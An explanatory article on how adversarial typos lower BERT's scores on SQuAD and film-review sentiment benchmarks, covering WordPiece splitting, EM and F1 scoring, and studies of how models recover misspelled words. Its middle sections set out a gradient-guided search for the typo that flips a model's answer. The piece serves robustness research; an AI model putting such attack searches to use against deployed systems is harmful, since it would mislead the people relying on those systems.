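# Adversarial typos and the robustness of BERT on question answering benchmarks

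## How BERT answers questions and how the answers are scored

BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018, became a common basis for programs that answer a question by finding the answer in a given text. Researchers usually test these programs on clean text, but people make typos when they type questions, and a single wrong letter can change the answer. Some studies report that typos lower scores by about one point out of a hundred, while others report a drop of more than fifty. These figures are hard to compare without knowing how BERT finds an answer and how the benchmarks score it.

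### Selecting a span

Extractive question answering means answering a question by selecting a span, or continuous stretch of words, from a given passage, which some papers call the context. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known benchmark for it, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. One of its passages describes precipitation as a product of "atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". To answer it, a reader has to find the right phrase and understand that "under" introduces a cause, not a place. The dataset doesn't list answer options, so any span in the passage could be the answer, and a 100-word passage contains 5,050 spans (100 × 101 / 2).

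Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, combine the question and passage into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence starts with a special classification token, CLS, followed by the question, a separator and the passage. For each token, the model adds up three learned vectors, which represent the token itself, its position, and whether it belongs to the question or the passage. The resulting vectors go through 12 layers in the base version of BERT (110 million parameters) and 24 in the large version (340 million). Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the vectors of all the other tokens, to the left and to the right. By the last layer, the vector for "gravity" in the passage therefore depends on every word of the question, including any misspelled one.

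To turn these vectors into an answer, developers fine-tune BERT, which means that they continue its training on questions with known answers. This step adds only two new vectors, a start vector *S* and an end vector *E*. If *T<sub>i</sub>* is the final vector of token *i*, the probability that the answer starts at token *i* is

$$P_{\text{start}}(i) = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_k e^{S \cdot T_k}}$$

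and the probability that it ends at token *j* is

$$P_{\text{end}}(j) = \frac{e^{E \cdot T_j}}{\sum_k e^{E \cdot T_k}}$$

where the sums run over the tokens of the passage. The score of the span from *i* to *j* is

$$\text{score}(i,j) = S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j, \qquad j \ge i$$

and the system returns the span with the highest score. This is the same as choosing the span with the largest product of start and end probability.

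The formula scores the start and end of an answer separately, requiring only that the end not come before the start, so a typo can move one and leave the other in place. Suppose the start score is 4.5 for "gravity" and 4.0 for "under", and the end score for "gravity" is 6.0. The model then answers "gravity", which scores 10.5, over "under gravity", which scores 10.0. If a typo in the question lowers the start score of "gravity" by 0.6 and changes nothing else, the answer becomes "under gravity".

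A sentiment classifier built on BERT has the same layers, but it takes a single text as input. One added layer computes a probability for each label from the final vector of the CLS token alone. The simplest classifiers have two possible outputs, positive and negative, while the question answering system has thousands.

### Exact match and F1

Papers on SQuAD report two scores, exact match (EM) and F1. The official scoring script, which Hugging Face hosts, first converts the predicted answer and the reference answer to lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the". A question gets an EM of 1 if the two strings are then identical, and 0 if they are not. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the prediction has *p* words, the reference has *r* words and they share *c* words, then

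$$\text{precision} = \frac{c}{p}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{c}{r}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2c}{p + r}$$

Where a question has several reference answers, the script keeps the best result. It then averages over all questions and multiplies by 100.

If BERT predicts "under gravity" and the reference is "gravity", the strings differ, so EM is 0. They share one word, which gives a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2/3. Leaving out a word can lower F1 by the same amount. In an example from Stanford University's *CS 224N Default Final Project* (2021), a course handout, the answer "Einstein" gets an F1 of 66.67% against the reference "Albert Einstein". A span from the wrong part of the passage usually scores 0 on both measures. A typo that shifts one edge of the answer "gravity" by a word therefore lowers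 EM from 1 to 0 but F1 only from 1 to 2/3, so the same damage can look larger or smaller in a study that reports only one of the two scores.

In tests by Devlin and colleagues, BERT base scored 80.8 EM and 88.5 F1 on unaltered SQuAD questions. The 19.2% of answers that did not match exactly contributed 7.7 points of that F1, an average of about 0.4 out of 1 each, so many of them must have overlapped with the right answer. In the 2016 paper, Rajpurkar and colleagues found a similar gap for people, who scored 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1. They attributed most of the mismatches to optional words, as in "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

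The scoring script compares the text of a system's answer with the reference answer and ignores its position in the passage. If a typo falls inside the answer in the passage, a system can select the correct span and still lose the point because the misspelled text doesn't match the reference.

### The datasets and their floors

SQuAD draws on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers wrote up to five questions on each paragraph, and the interface blocked copying and pasting so that they would use their own words. In SQuAD 1.1, a revision of the original release, every question has an answer in the passage. Its development set has 10,570 questions. Researchers altering the questions use this set because the organisers keep the test set secret. Picking a phrase at random scored only 1.1 EM and 4.1 F1 on the original release.

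*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the passage does not answer. Crowdworkers wrote these questions to look answerable, with a plausible wrong answer in the passage. For example, one passage mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty on whale hunting that it does not name. The question asks for the treaty's name, and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

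To let BERT abstain on such questions, Devlin and colleagues treat "no answer" as a span that starts and ends at the CLS token. Its score is *S · C + E · C*, where *C* is that token's final vector. BERT gives an answer only if the best span in the passage beats this score by more than a threshold. They chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the development set.

A correct abstention earns full marks in both EM and F1, which creates a high floor. Of the 11,873 questions in the development set, 5,945 have no answer. A system that always abstains gets all of these right and all the others wrong, and so scores 5,945 / 11,873, or 50.07, on both measures. (On the test set the share is slightly lower and the same strategy scores 48.9.)

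Ma, Cui and colleagues (2020) report in *CharBERT* that BERT's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 76.3 to 50.1 when they added misspellings. A system that abstains on every question would get the same score (50.07 before rounding). BERT may not have abstained every time, since a mixture of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can produce the same total. But Ma and colleagues searched for the best abstention threshold in their SQuAD 2.0 experiments. If they repeated the search on the misspelled set, the score could not have fallen below 50.07, because a high enough threshold makes the system abstain on every question. The 26-point loss may therefore be the largest that SQuAD 2.0 can show, while on SQuAD 1.1 the score could fall by more than 80 points.

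Some typo studies use XQuAD, a multilingual dataset built from SQuAD. For *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) had professional translators translate 240 paragraphs and 1,190 questions from the SQuAD 1.1 development set into ten languages. With so few questions, an EM of 80 has a standard error of about 1.2 points, compared with 0.4 on the full development set. Comparing the same questions with and without typos reduces the uncertainty, but a one-point loss on XQuAD is still weak evidence that typos hurt performance.

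The sentiment classification benchmark usually used for comparison is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). For *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) collected 11,855 sentences from film reviews, split them into 215,154 phrases and had three people judge each phrase. Many later studies leave out neutral sentences and use only the labels positive and negative. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020), which found BERT much more brittle in question answering than in sentiment classification, used this version. It has 6,920 training, 872 development and 1,821 test sentences. Guessing is right about half the time, so accuracy on this version also has a floor near 50%.

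### Where the question came from

Researchers were testing language systems on altered text before BERT existed. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a distracting sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. To write it, their method replaced words in the question with similar or opposite ones and added a made-up answer. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar where necessary. Across sixteen systems, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People lost only 3.4 points when the distracting sentence was picked at random instead of being the worst of several.

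Typos test whether a system changes its answer because of an edit that should not matter, a fault Jia and Liang call oversensitivity. The systems in their study showed the opposite fault, overstability, by failing to react to an edit that mattered. A system can have both faults, and fixing one may not help with the other. Jia and Liang also found that training on distracting sentences gave only narrow protection. It raised one system's F1 on the attack from 34.8 to 70.4, but the retrained system scored only 39.2 when they moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and changed the set of false answers.

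In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) fed misspelled French, German and Czech to systems that translate into English. One of the German systems, Nematus, splits words into pieces much as BERT does. On clean text it scored 34.2 in BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation that runs from 0 to 100. Swapping two neighbouring letters in every word of four letters or more lowered the score to 3.4, and replacing one letter in each word with one from a neighbouring key lowered it to 0.6. With misspellings that people had made, Nematus scored 10.7. Belinkov and Bisk had such misspellings for only about 40% of the words in the German test text and left the rest intact, so the higher score does not show that human errors are milder.

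Training systems on misspelled text had mixed results. A French system trained on keyboard typos improved from 8.3 to 38.9 on such typos, but it scored 16.9 on human misspellings, slightly below the 17.4 it had reached without the extra training. In a sample of about 40 German errors, the most common causes were spelling by sound and missing letters, and the artificial typos imitated neither.

### Adversarial, random and natural typos

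Studies of BERT use three main kinds of typo, which differ in origin but can look the same. An adversarial typo is one that somebody with access to the model searched for and chose because it changes the model's answer. A random typo comes from a program that alters letters without using the model. A natural typo is one that a person made while typing. The typo in "What causes precipitatoin to fall?" could be any of the three. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) point out in their survey, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, that any misspelling a program generates could also occur naturally.

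Belinkov and Bisk's human misspellings fall between these kinds. People made the errors in other texts, and a program inserted them into the test sentences. Belinkov and Bisk called them "natural" and Sperduti and Moreo call them "hybrid", but "collected misspellings" is a plainer name. They preserve the kinds of mistakes people make, but not how often people make them or in which sentences.

The choice between adversarial and random typos can account for a very large difference in results. Let *N(q)* be the set of typos that a study allows in question *q*, and let *v(q′)* be the score of the system's answer to the misspelled question *q′*. Over *n* questions, a perfect adversarial search and a random draw measure

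$$\text{adversarial} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q} \min_{q' \in N(q)} v(q'), \qquad \text{random} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q} \operatorname*{mean}_{q' \in N(q)} v(q')$$

A system's score under the worst possible typos can never be higher than its average score under random ones. If each question allows 50 typos and exactly one makes the system answer wrongly, a random typo has a 2% chance of being that one, so a system that starts at 100 drops to 98 on average. A search that tries all 50 always finds it, so the score drops to zero. Real searches try only some of the candidates, so even a very low adversarial score may be higher than the score under the worst typos.

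## What a typo does to the words BERT reads

BERT's tokenizer splits each word into pieces from a fixed list, and the model receives these pieces, called tokens, rather than individual letters. A typo can therefore affect BERT only by changing the tokens, and some typos change them much more than others.

### How WordPiece splits a word

The list, or vocabulary, has about 30,000 entries, from whole words down to single letters. In the code that Hugging Face publishes, the tokenizer first separates the text at spaces and punctuation marks. For "uncased" versions of BERT it also converts capitals to lower case and removes accents, so a wrong capital letter makes no difference. It then applies WordPiece to each word:

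1. Starting at the first letter, take the longest string that is in the vocabulary.
2. Starting at the next unused letter, do the same again, but use only entries that begin with "##", a mark for pieces that continue a word.
3. Repeat until the word ends. If no entry fits at some point, replace the whole word with a single "unknown" token.

The method is greedy, meaning it always takes the longest piece available and never goes back to try a shorter one. Song and Zhou (2021), in *A Fast WordPiece Tokenization System*, illustrate it with a vocabulary of five entries: a, abcd, ##b, ##bc and ##z. The word "abcd" is a single piece. If a typo replaces its last letter with z, "abcz" splits into a, ##bc, ##z. The first piece changes even though the error is at the end of the word. If the typo adds a z instead, "abcdz" splits into abcd, ##z and keeps the original piece.

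A tokenizer can mark a whole word as "unknown" because one letter has no match in its vocabulary. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which three letters of a word match and the fourth does not. This rarely happens to English words in BERT because its vocabulary includes single letters.

Sun and colleagues give a real example, "inspird" for "inspire". The vocabulary has no entry for "inspird", "inspir", "inspi" or "insp", so the first piece is "ins". The longest match for the remaining "pird" is ##pi, which leaves ##rd. The table shows this split, another example from Sun and colleagues, and three from *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020).

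| Typo | Correct word | Misspelled word | Pieces after the typo | Original pieces kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter added at the end | robustness (robust, ##ness) | robustnesss | robust, ##ness, ##s | both |
| Keyboard substitution | inspire | inspird | ins, ##pi, ##rd | none |
| Keyboard substitution | nature | natuee | nat, ##ue, ##e | none |
| Keyboard substitution | rather | rathee | rat, ##hee | none |
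| Keyboard substitution | its | 8ts | 8, ##ts | none |

The new pieces can be misleading as well as unfamiliar, as with the "rat" in "rathee". Sometimes the misspelling is itself in the vocabulary. In the same sentence, Kumar and colleagues changed "and" to "abd", which stayed in one piece, so the tokenization doesn't show that it is an error.

Ma and colleagues illustrate a deleted letter with the word "backhand", which splits into "back" and "hand". Without the k, it splits into "b", "ach" and "and". They do not name the tokenizer that produced these splits, and BERT's may differ. WordPiece picks the longest match in its vocabulary, so it would start with "b" only if longer matches such as "ba" and "bach" were missing.

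### Which typos leave the pieces intact

If a word is a single piece, the only one-letter typo that can leave that piece intact is a letter added at the end. Deleting, replacing or swapping letters, or inserting one in the middle, breaks up the string that the vocabulary entry has to match. A letter added at the front leaves the string whole, but the string no longer starts the word, so it would need a different entry with the ## mark. With a letter added at the end, as in "applee", the original word is still the longest match unless the misspelling has its own entry.

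When BERT splits a word into several pieces, a typo can change more than one of them, but some may stay intact. A typo near the end of the word usually leaves the earlier pieces unchanged, while one near the start can also change where the later pieces begin.

Ma and colleagues counted how often this happens when they deleted one random letter from each noun in the development set of CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text for training programs to find names. BERT's tokenizer splits nearly 28% of these nouns even without a typo. After the deletion, about 78% of the nouns had completely different pieces and 77% had a different number of pieces.

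Most of the 78% comes from words that BERT stores as a single piece. These make up about 72% of the nouns, and none of them can keep its piece after losing a letter. If both percentages refer to the same nouns, only about 6 of the 78 percentage points come from the 28% that BERT already splits, so nearly four-fifths of these split words kept at least one piece. By this measure, the common words that BERT stores whole are more fragile than the words it splits.

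Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, made a similar count for keyboard substitutions and swaps. They took adjectives from a list of positive and negative words and changed only letters in the middle. For BERT, 36% of the typos destroyed the only piece of a single-piece word, 14% destroyed every piece of a multi-piece word, and 49% left at least one piece intact. Among words that BERT already splits, the share that kept a piece was again nearly four-fifths (49% out of 63%). The total damage was lower than in the CoNLL-2003 count mainly because more of these adjectives had several pieces.

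Li and colleagues also measured how far a typo moves BERT's representation of a word. For each word, without any surrounding sentence, they averaged the vectors of its pieces and computed the cosine similarity between the correct and misspelled forms, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The average was 0.34 for single-piece words that lost their piece, 0.41 for longer words that lost all their pieces and 0.58 for words that kept at least one. The similarity between a correct word and the unrelated word "the" was 0.69, higher than any of these. One word is a rough baseline, but the typos clearly moved the vectors a long way.

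BERT still recovered some of the meaning of misspelled words. Li and colleagues trained it to label words as positive or negative, then tested it on misspelled versions of words it had labelled correctly. It was still right for 59% of the single-piece words, 66% of the multi-piece words that lost every piece and 79% of those that kept one. Guessing would give about 50%.

The type of typo made less difference than its position. The average similarity was 0.39 for keyboard substitutions, 0.45 for swaps and 0.36 for a single repeated letter. Repeating a letter is a form of insertion, which Sun and colleagues found to be the least harmful typo in sentiment classification. Their explanation, which used the example "applee", holds only for letters added at the end. Li and colleagues also collected words with repeated letters from Twitter, such as "crazzyyyy", and only 22% of them kept all their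 original pieces. The similarity was 0.70 when the extra pieces came at the end and 0.59 when they came in the middle, but the second group was very small.

Misspellings that added more pieces also did more harm. Li and colleagues compared at least three misspellings of each of 23 words, where each misspelling added the same piece a different number of times, as in "amazinggggg". For 17 of the words, misspellings with more added pieces always had lower similarity.

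### From changed pieces to a wrong answer

In extractive question answering, a word from the question often appears in the passage too. In the SQuAD example, both copies of "precipitation" have the same pieces, so they start with the same token vectors. This makes it easier for BERT to connect the question with the right sentence through attention, which combines the tokens' vectors in each layer. If the question contains "precipitatoin" instead, the two copies start with different token vectors, and BERT loses a cue to where the answer is.

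The changes in pieces and vectors have been measured, but the step from a lost match to a wrong answer is an inference. The closest evidence comes from search, where *Investigating the Successes and Failures of BERT for Passage Re-Ranking* (2019) describes a query in which BERT's attention linked "confident" to "confidence" in the passage that answered it. This is one example, and a strong attention link does not prove that BERT relied on it. The example also suggests that BERT can connect two words that are not identical, so a typo need not break the link. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) reports that a search system based on BERT recovers from some typos, and suggests that these are cases where the pieces stay intact. A direct test on SQuAD would put the same misspelling in both the question and the passage. If the lost match is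 the main problem, much of the lost score should come back.

Sun and colleagues used film reviews to try to test whether the splitting itself causes BERT's errors. They searched for typos that made BERT misclassify reviews, then tested two classifiers that do not use WordPiece on the same typos. One typo per sentence lowered these classifiers' accuracy by about 6 points and BERT's by about 23. But the search had selected the typos for their effect on BERT, so other models would probably have lost less accuracy however they split words.

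Several things could still lead BERT to the right answer. The question "What causes precipitatoin to fall?" still contains "causes" and "fall", and the passage says that precipitation "falls under gravity". The passage also contains the correct spelling, which BERT can use as context for the misspelled word. BERT practised using context in pretraining, the general training before fine-tuning, when it had to predict hidden words from the rest of the text. It may also have seen common misspellings often enough in pretraining to learn what they mean. No measurement on SQuAD separates these effects.

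There is some evidence that context helps BERT with split words in general. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) compared BERT's estimates of how similar two words are with reference ratings. In three of its word sets, the estimates from early layers were worse for pairs with a split word than for pairs of whole words. The study concludes that split words gain more from the later layers, where the vectors contain more context. Splits that followed a word's structure nearly always gave better results than splits that cut through a root, such as salts, ##hak, ##er for "saltshaker". These words were spelled correctly, but typos often produce the same kind of bad split.

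### How newer models recover a misspelled word

Researchers have studied recovery from typos more closely in large generative models, which produce text one token at a time. Like BERT, these models split words into pieces, but they read only from left to right, and most are far larger. The results show what this general type of network can do, but they may not hold for BERT.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) examined Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as BERT base. They took words that the model stores as single tokens, split them into pieces without changing their spelling, and fed them to the model after 100 tokens of ordinary text. At each layer, they checked which vocabulary entry was closest to the vector of the word's last piece. The closest entry was the original word for more than 80% of words at the best layer, and for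 93.2% in at least one layer. When they split words by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter instead, these figures fell to about 40% and 66%, which shows that typos make recovery harder than splitting alone does.

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for the parts of a network that respond to typos. They gave versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 a definition such as "a young swan" and asked for the word, "cygnet". They inserted a random letter or digit into an important word of the definition and selected the 0.5% of neurons whose activity rose most. To avoid selecting neurons that respond to any split word, they also compared this activity with the activity for correctly spelled words split into the same number of pieces.

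Many of these "typo neurons" were in the middle layers, where models combine information from the wider context. Switching them off in the smallest Gemma model lowered its accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. But accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so the neurons do more than repair typos. Tsuji and colleagues also note that their method does not separate neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disrupts.

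Two studies from 2026 give stronger evidence of how models put words back together, although both used correctly spelled text. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, split multiple-choice questions into single characters. Accuracy fell by 2 to 9 points in a Gemma and a Qwen model, but by 31 to 36 points in a smaller Llama model. Yang and colleagues could still identify between 51% and 97% of the original tokens from the models' internal vectors. Removing the part of the vectors that represented these tokens lowered accuracy substantially when the removal started in the early layers, but had little effect when it was limited to late layers. The models therefore rebuild the words early and rely on them to answer.

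Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this process in twelve generative models. In Llama 2, they split "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or". They then copied the output of one early attention layer, at the position of "or", from the run with "poor" into the run with "error". The model then built a representation of "poor" instead of "error". Attention had carried information from the first piece to the last, where the next part of the layer combined the two.

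The number of layers this takes depends on how a model represents the order of tokens. It took 1 to 5 layers in models that encode relative positions through rotation, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a separate vector for each position, as BERT does. BERT base has 12 layers, so a similar process could take up a third or more of them, leaving fewer for comparing the question with the passage. But Busigin and Pinter did not test BERT, which can also use the words that come after a typo.

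## Searching for the most damaging typo

Whether a typo changes BERT's answer depends on which word it falls in and how the tokenizer splits the misspelled word. An attacker with access to the model can find a damaging typo by trying one after another until the answer changes. When Sun and colleagues did this to the questions of SQuAD 1.1, a single typo per question, chosen this way, lowered BERT's exact-match score from 80.4 to 23.6.

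### How the search works

The search starts with a text, its correct answer or label, and a budget *K*, which is the largest number of typos it may add. It then repeats these steps:

1. Split the text into WordPiece tokens and measure how sensitive the model's loss is to each one.
2. Pick the most sensitive piece and trace it back to the word it came from.
3. Generate typos of that word.
4. Put each typo into the text in turn and run the model. Stop as soon as the prediction changes.
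5. If no typo works, keep the one with the highest score and return to step 1, unless the text already has *K* typos.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is, and training works by lowering it. For extractive question answering, the usual loss is

$$L = -\log P_{\text{start}}(s) - \log P_{\text{end}}(e)$$

where *s* and *e* are the first and last tokens of the correct answer. It is close to 0 when the model is confident in the right span, and it grows as the two probabilities fall. The sensitivity of piece *i* is the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to that piece's vector *w<sub>i</sub>*:

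$$g_i = \lVert \nabla_{w_i} L \rVert$$

If the vector changes by a small amount *δ*, the loss changes by about ∇*L · δ*, which is at most *g<sub>i</sub>* times the length of *δ*. A large gradient therefore marks a piece where a small change could increase the loss a lot. Sun and colleagues call the words that contain such pieces "informative".

The gradient can suggest which word to attack, but it can't show which typo of that word will work, because a typo is rarely a small change to BERT's input. It replaces the word's pieces with others, often a different number of them. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Encodings* that this rules out searching by gradient alone for typos that fool BERT. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by using the gradient only to choose the word and then trying typos of it on the model.

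The attack uses six kinds of typo. Insertion adds a character or a space ("oh!" becomes "ooh!"), deletion drops a character ("school" becomes "schol"), and a swap reverses two neighbouring characters. Keyboard substitution, called "mistype" in the paper, replaces a character with one from a nearby key ("oh" becomes "0h"). The other two imitate spelling mistakes rather than typing mistakes. One replaces a letter with another that sounds similar ("egg" becomes "agg"), and the other uses a misspelling from Wikipedia's list of common errors.

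To test whether the choice of word matters, Sun and colleagues ran the search with typos placed in the word with the largest gradient, the word with the smallest gradient, or a random word.

The pseudocode that Sun and colleagues published can't be exactly what they ran. Step 4 runs the model on the text without the new typo, step 5 never updates the score that the next typo has to beat, and there is no line for choosing a random word. These look like mistakes in writing it down, so the steps above follow the evident intention. Other gaps are harder to fill. Sun and colleagues don't define the score, which has to rise as the model gets closer to a mistake, or the search would keep the least harmful typo. They also describe a success in one place as a change from the model's original prediction, while the pseudocode compares the new prediction with the correct label. The difference matters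 for questions that BERT already gets wrong, because under the first definition a typo that corrects the answer would count as a success.

### One typo in a SQuAD question

Sun and colleagues used the uncased base BERT model and added typos to the questions but not the passages. They stopped at one typo per question because it had already lowered the scores so much.

| Word that received the typo | EM | Loss in EM (points) | F1 | Loss in F1 (points) |
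|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean score) | 80.4 | – | 88.2 | – |
| Largest gradient | 23.6 | 56.8 | 45.9 | 42.3 |
| Random word | 35.6 | 44.8 | 60.5 | 27.7 |
| Smallest gradient | 41.8 | 38.6 | 67.6 | 20.6 |

A typo in the word with the largest gradient lowered EM by 71% and F1 by 48% in relative terms. EM was 18 points higher when the typo was in the word with the smallest gradient, so the choice of word clearly mattered. But even then EM fell by 38.6 points, about two-thirds of the largest loss. If the gradient is a good guide to importance, these words contribute little to BERT's answers. In film reviews, a typo in such a word lowered the score by only 1.2 points.

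Most of the loss on SQuAD must therefore come from something other than choosing an important word. Part of the explanation is that an answer span can be wrong in more ways than a sentiment label can. Another part may be the rule that stops the search when the prediction changes. In sentiment classification, a change means that "positive" becomes "negative", but Sun and colleagues don't say what counts as a change in question answering. If any different span counts, the search stops when "gravity" becomes "under gravity", and BERT scores zero on exact match (EM) for an answer that is still essentially correct.

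The F1 scores suggest that this happened often. If the typos affected only answers that had matched exactly before, the answers that stopped matching would have kept an average F1 of 1 − 20.6/38.6, or 0.47, in the smallest-gradient condition and 0.26 in the largest-gradient condition. So when the typo was in an unimportant word, many of the new answers must have overlapped with the correct one. The loss in EM therefore overstates how often BERT was led to a different part of the passage. The overlap doesn't prove that the search stopped at any change of span, because a typo chosen in some other way can also move the edge of an answer.

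### Up to ten typos in a film review

For sentiment classification, Sun and colleagues used the SST development set and raised the limit to ten typos. The table shows BERT's accuracy. The figures for random words are averages of five runs, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.4 points.

| Typos allowed (*K*) | Largest gradient | Random word | Smallest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
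| 1 | 69.0 | 86.1 | 91.7 |
| 2 | 62.3 | 80.6 | 90.4 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 74.8 | 89.0 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 87.2 |
| 7 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 84.9 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 39.3 | 83.9 |

A second table in the paper gives 70.3 instead of 69.0 for one typo in the word with the largest gradient, although the two tables agree for two to five typos. Sun and colleagues report a loss of 22.6 points in their text, which matches 70.3. The difference is about 11 sentences and doesn't affect their conclusions.

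The gradient was a very good guide to which words mattered when the attack made only one typo, but with seven or more, misspelling random words did more damage than misspelling those with the largest gradients. Sun and colleagues explain that the largest-gradient search keeps returning to words it has already misspelled, so it stops making progress at a score of 53.0. They suggest that an attacker mix the two strategies.

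BERT was not necessarily guessing when it scored 53.0, which they also describe as close to chance. The search stops once the label changes, so the accuracy is the share of sentences in which every attempt failed, and that share can fall below 50%. In the random-word condition it was 39.3. Typos that only made the reviews unreadable would leave a classifier right about half the time. Accuracy falls well below that only if the procedure selects typos that turn correct labels into wrong ones.

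### Which typos did the most harm

Sun and colleagues also ran the search on SST with one type of typo at a time. Keyboard substitution did the most damage and insertion the least. They attribute the effect of keyboard substitution to unusual strings such as "0wn" and "9wn" for "own".

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, found that insertion, the mildest typo for Sun and colleagues, was the most harmful. They also attacked BERT on SST, but they tried every allowed edit in the sentence instead of first choosing a word. They left out short words and very common ones, and never changed the first or last letter of a word. One added letter lowered accuracy from 90.3 to 46.2, one keyboard substitution to 54.3, one deletion to 59.2 and one swap to 64.1.

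The number of possible typos of each type may explain the difference. Under Pruthi and colleagues' rules, an attacker can insert a letter into "beautiful" in about 200 ways and make a few dozen keyboard substitutions, but only 7 deletions and 6 swaps. The typo types rank in the same order by damage, and Pruthi and colleagues attribute their ranking to these differences in number. Sun and colleagues allowed only typos that are plausible on a keyboard, so their search may have had far fewer insertions to try. When a search is used to rank typo types, the ranking therefore partly reflects how many candidates each type offers.

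### Comparing BERT with other classifiers

Sun and colleagues tried the typos chosen for BERT on two classifiers of an older kind. Both use recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, and GloVe, a published set of word vectors. One also uses vectors for short strings of characters. One typo lowered the score of the GloVe-only classifier from 85.4 to 79.0 and that of the classifier with character vectors from 85.7 to 79.8. With five typos, they scored 75.8 and 76.4, far above BERT's 53.6.

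Sun and colleagues conclude that character information makes a model more robust. The evidence is thin, because with one typo the absolute losses of the two GloVe classifiers differ by only half a point, or about four sentences.

Pruthi and colleagues compared BERT with another model more fairly by searching for typos against each one separately. One typo lowered the score of a recurrent classifier that reads whole words from 79.2 to 58.6, a loss of about 21 points, while BERT lost 44.5 points under the same rules. BERT was still more fragile, but the word-based model lost more than three times as much as the GloVe classifiers had lost to typos meant for BERT.

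### Whether people notice the typos

Ten people looked at 100 of the altered film reviews for three seconds each and reported whether they saw a typo. With one typo allowed, they noticed errors in an average of 15.9 sentences in the largest-gradient condition, 19.8 in the smallest-gradient condition and 20.0 in the random-word condition. With five allowed, the averages were 18.8, 41.3 and 45.6.

Sun and colleagues conclude that people and BERT focus on different words. They suggest that typos in low-gradient words stand out to people because these words are often very common, as in "ut's a charming and often affecting journey", which BERT still classified correctly. But people noticed typos in random words slightly more often than those in low-gradient words, which this explanation doesn't predict.

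The large gap at five typos probably has a simpler cause, which is that the search stops when it succeeds. Many sentences in the largest-gradient condition therefore had only one or two typos. When there were more, they often fell in the same word. In the smallest-gradient condition, the search rarely succeeded, so it kept adding typos. With a budget of one, every sentence had one typo, and the gap was only about four sentences in a hundred.

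The test also measured whether people notice typos, not whether typos mislead them. Pruthi and colleagues checked whether typos mislead people, using 50 reviews that BERT misclassified after an attack. The sentiment was still clear to human readers in 48.

### What searching does to a score

The search selected each typo because it changed the model's prediction, although Sun and colleagues present the typos as natural ones that people make by accident. Each typo does look like an ordinary slip.

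By the definitions used here, the typos in all three conditions are adversarial, including the random-word one. In the algorithm as written, the conditions differ only in how they choose the word. The search then tries typos of that word until one changes the prediction. So 35.6 is BERT's EM under adversarial typos in randomly chosen words, not under random typos.

Sun and colleagues also mention "random modification", so they may have drawn a typo without searching. The low accuracy of 39.3 on SST doesn't settle whether they searched, because with a budget of ten, an attack that drew one random typo at each step and stopped at the first success would also select for wrong labels. On SQuAD, with a budget of one, only a search over typos of the chosen word could select for wrong answers.

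A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that each typo changes the answer with probability *p*, and that the search tries *m* typos independently. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - (1-p)^m$$

If *p* is 0.1 and *m* is 10, the search succeeds 65% of the time, although nine out of ten typos are harmless.

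| Chance that one typo changes the answer | After 10 tries | After 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99% |

Sun and colleagues don't report how many typos they tried per word, so any estimate of *p* from their scores is uncertain. BERT lost 56% of its exact matches on SQuAD when the typos were in random words. If the search tried ten typos per word, the formula gives a *p* of about 8%, and a single typo drawn without a search would lower EM by about 6 points instead of 45. If it tried thirty, the drop would be about 2 points.

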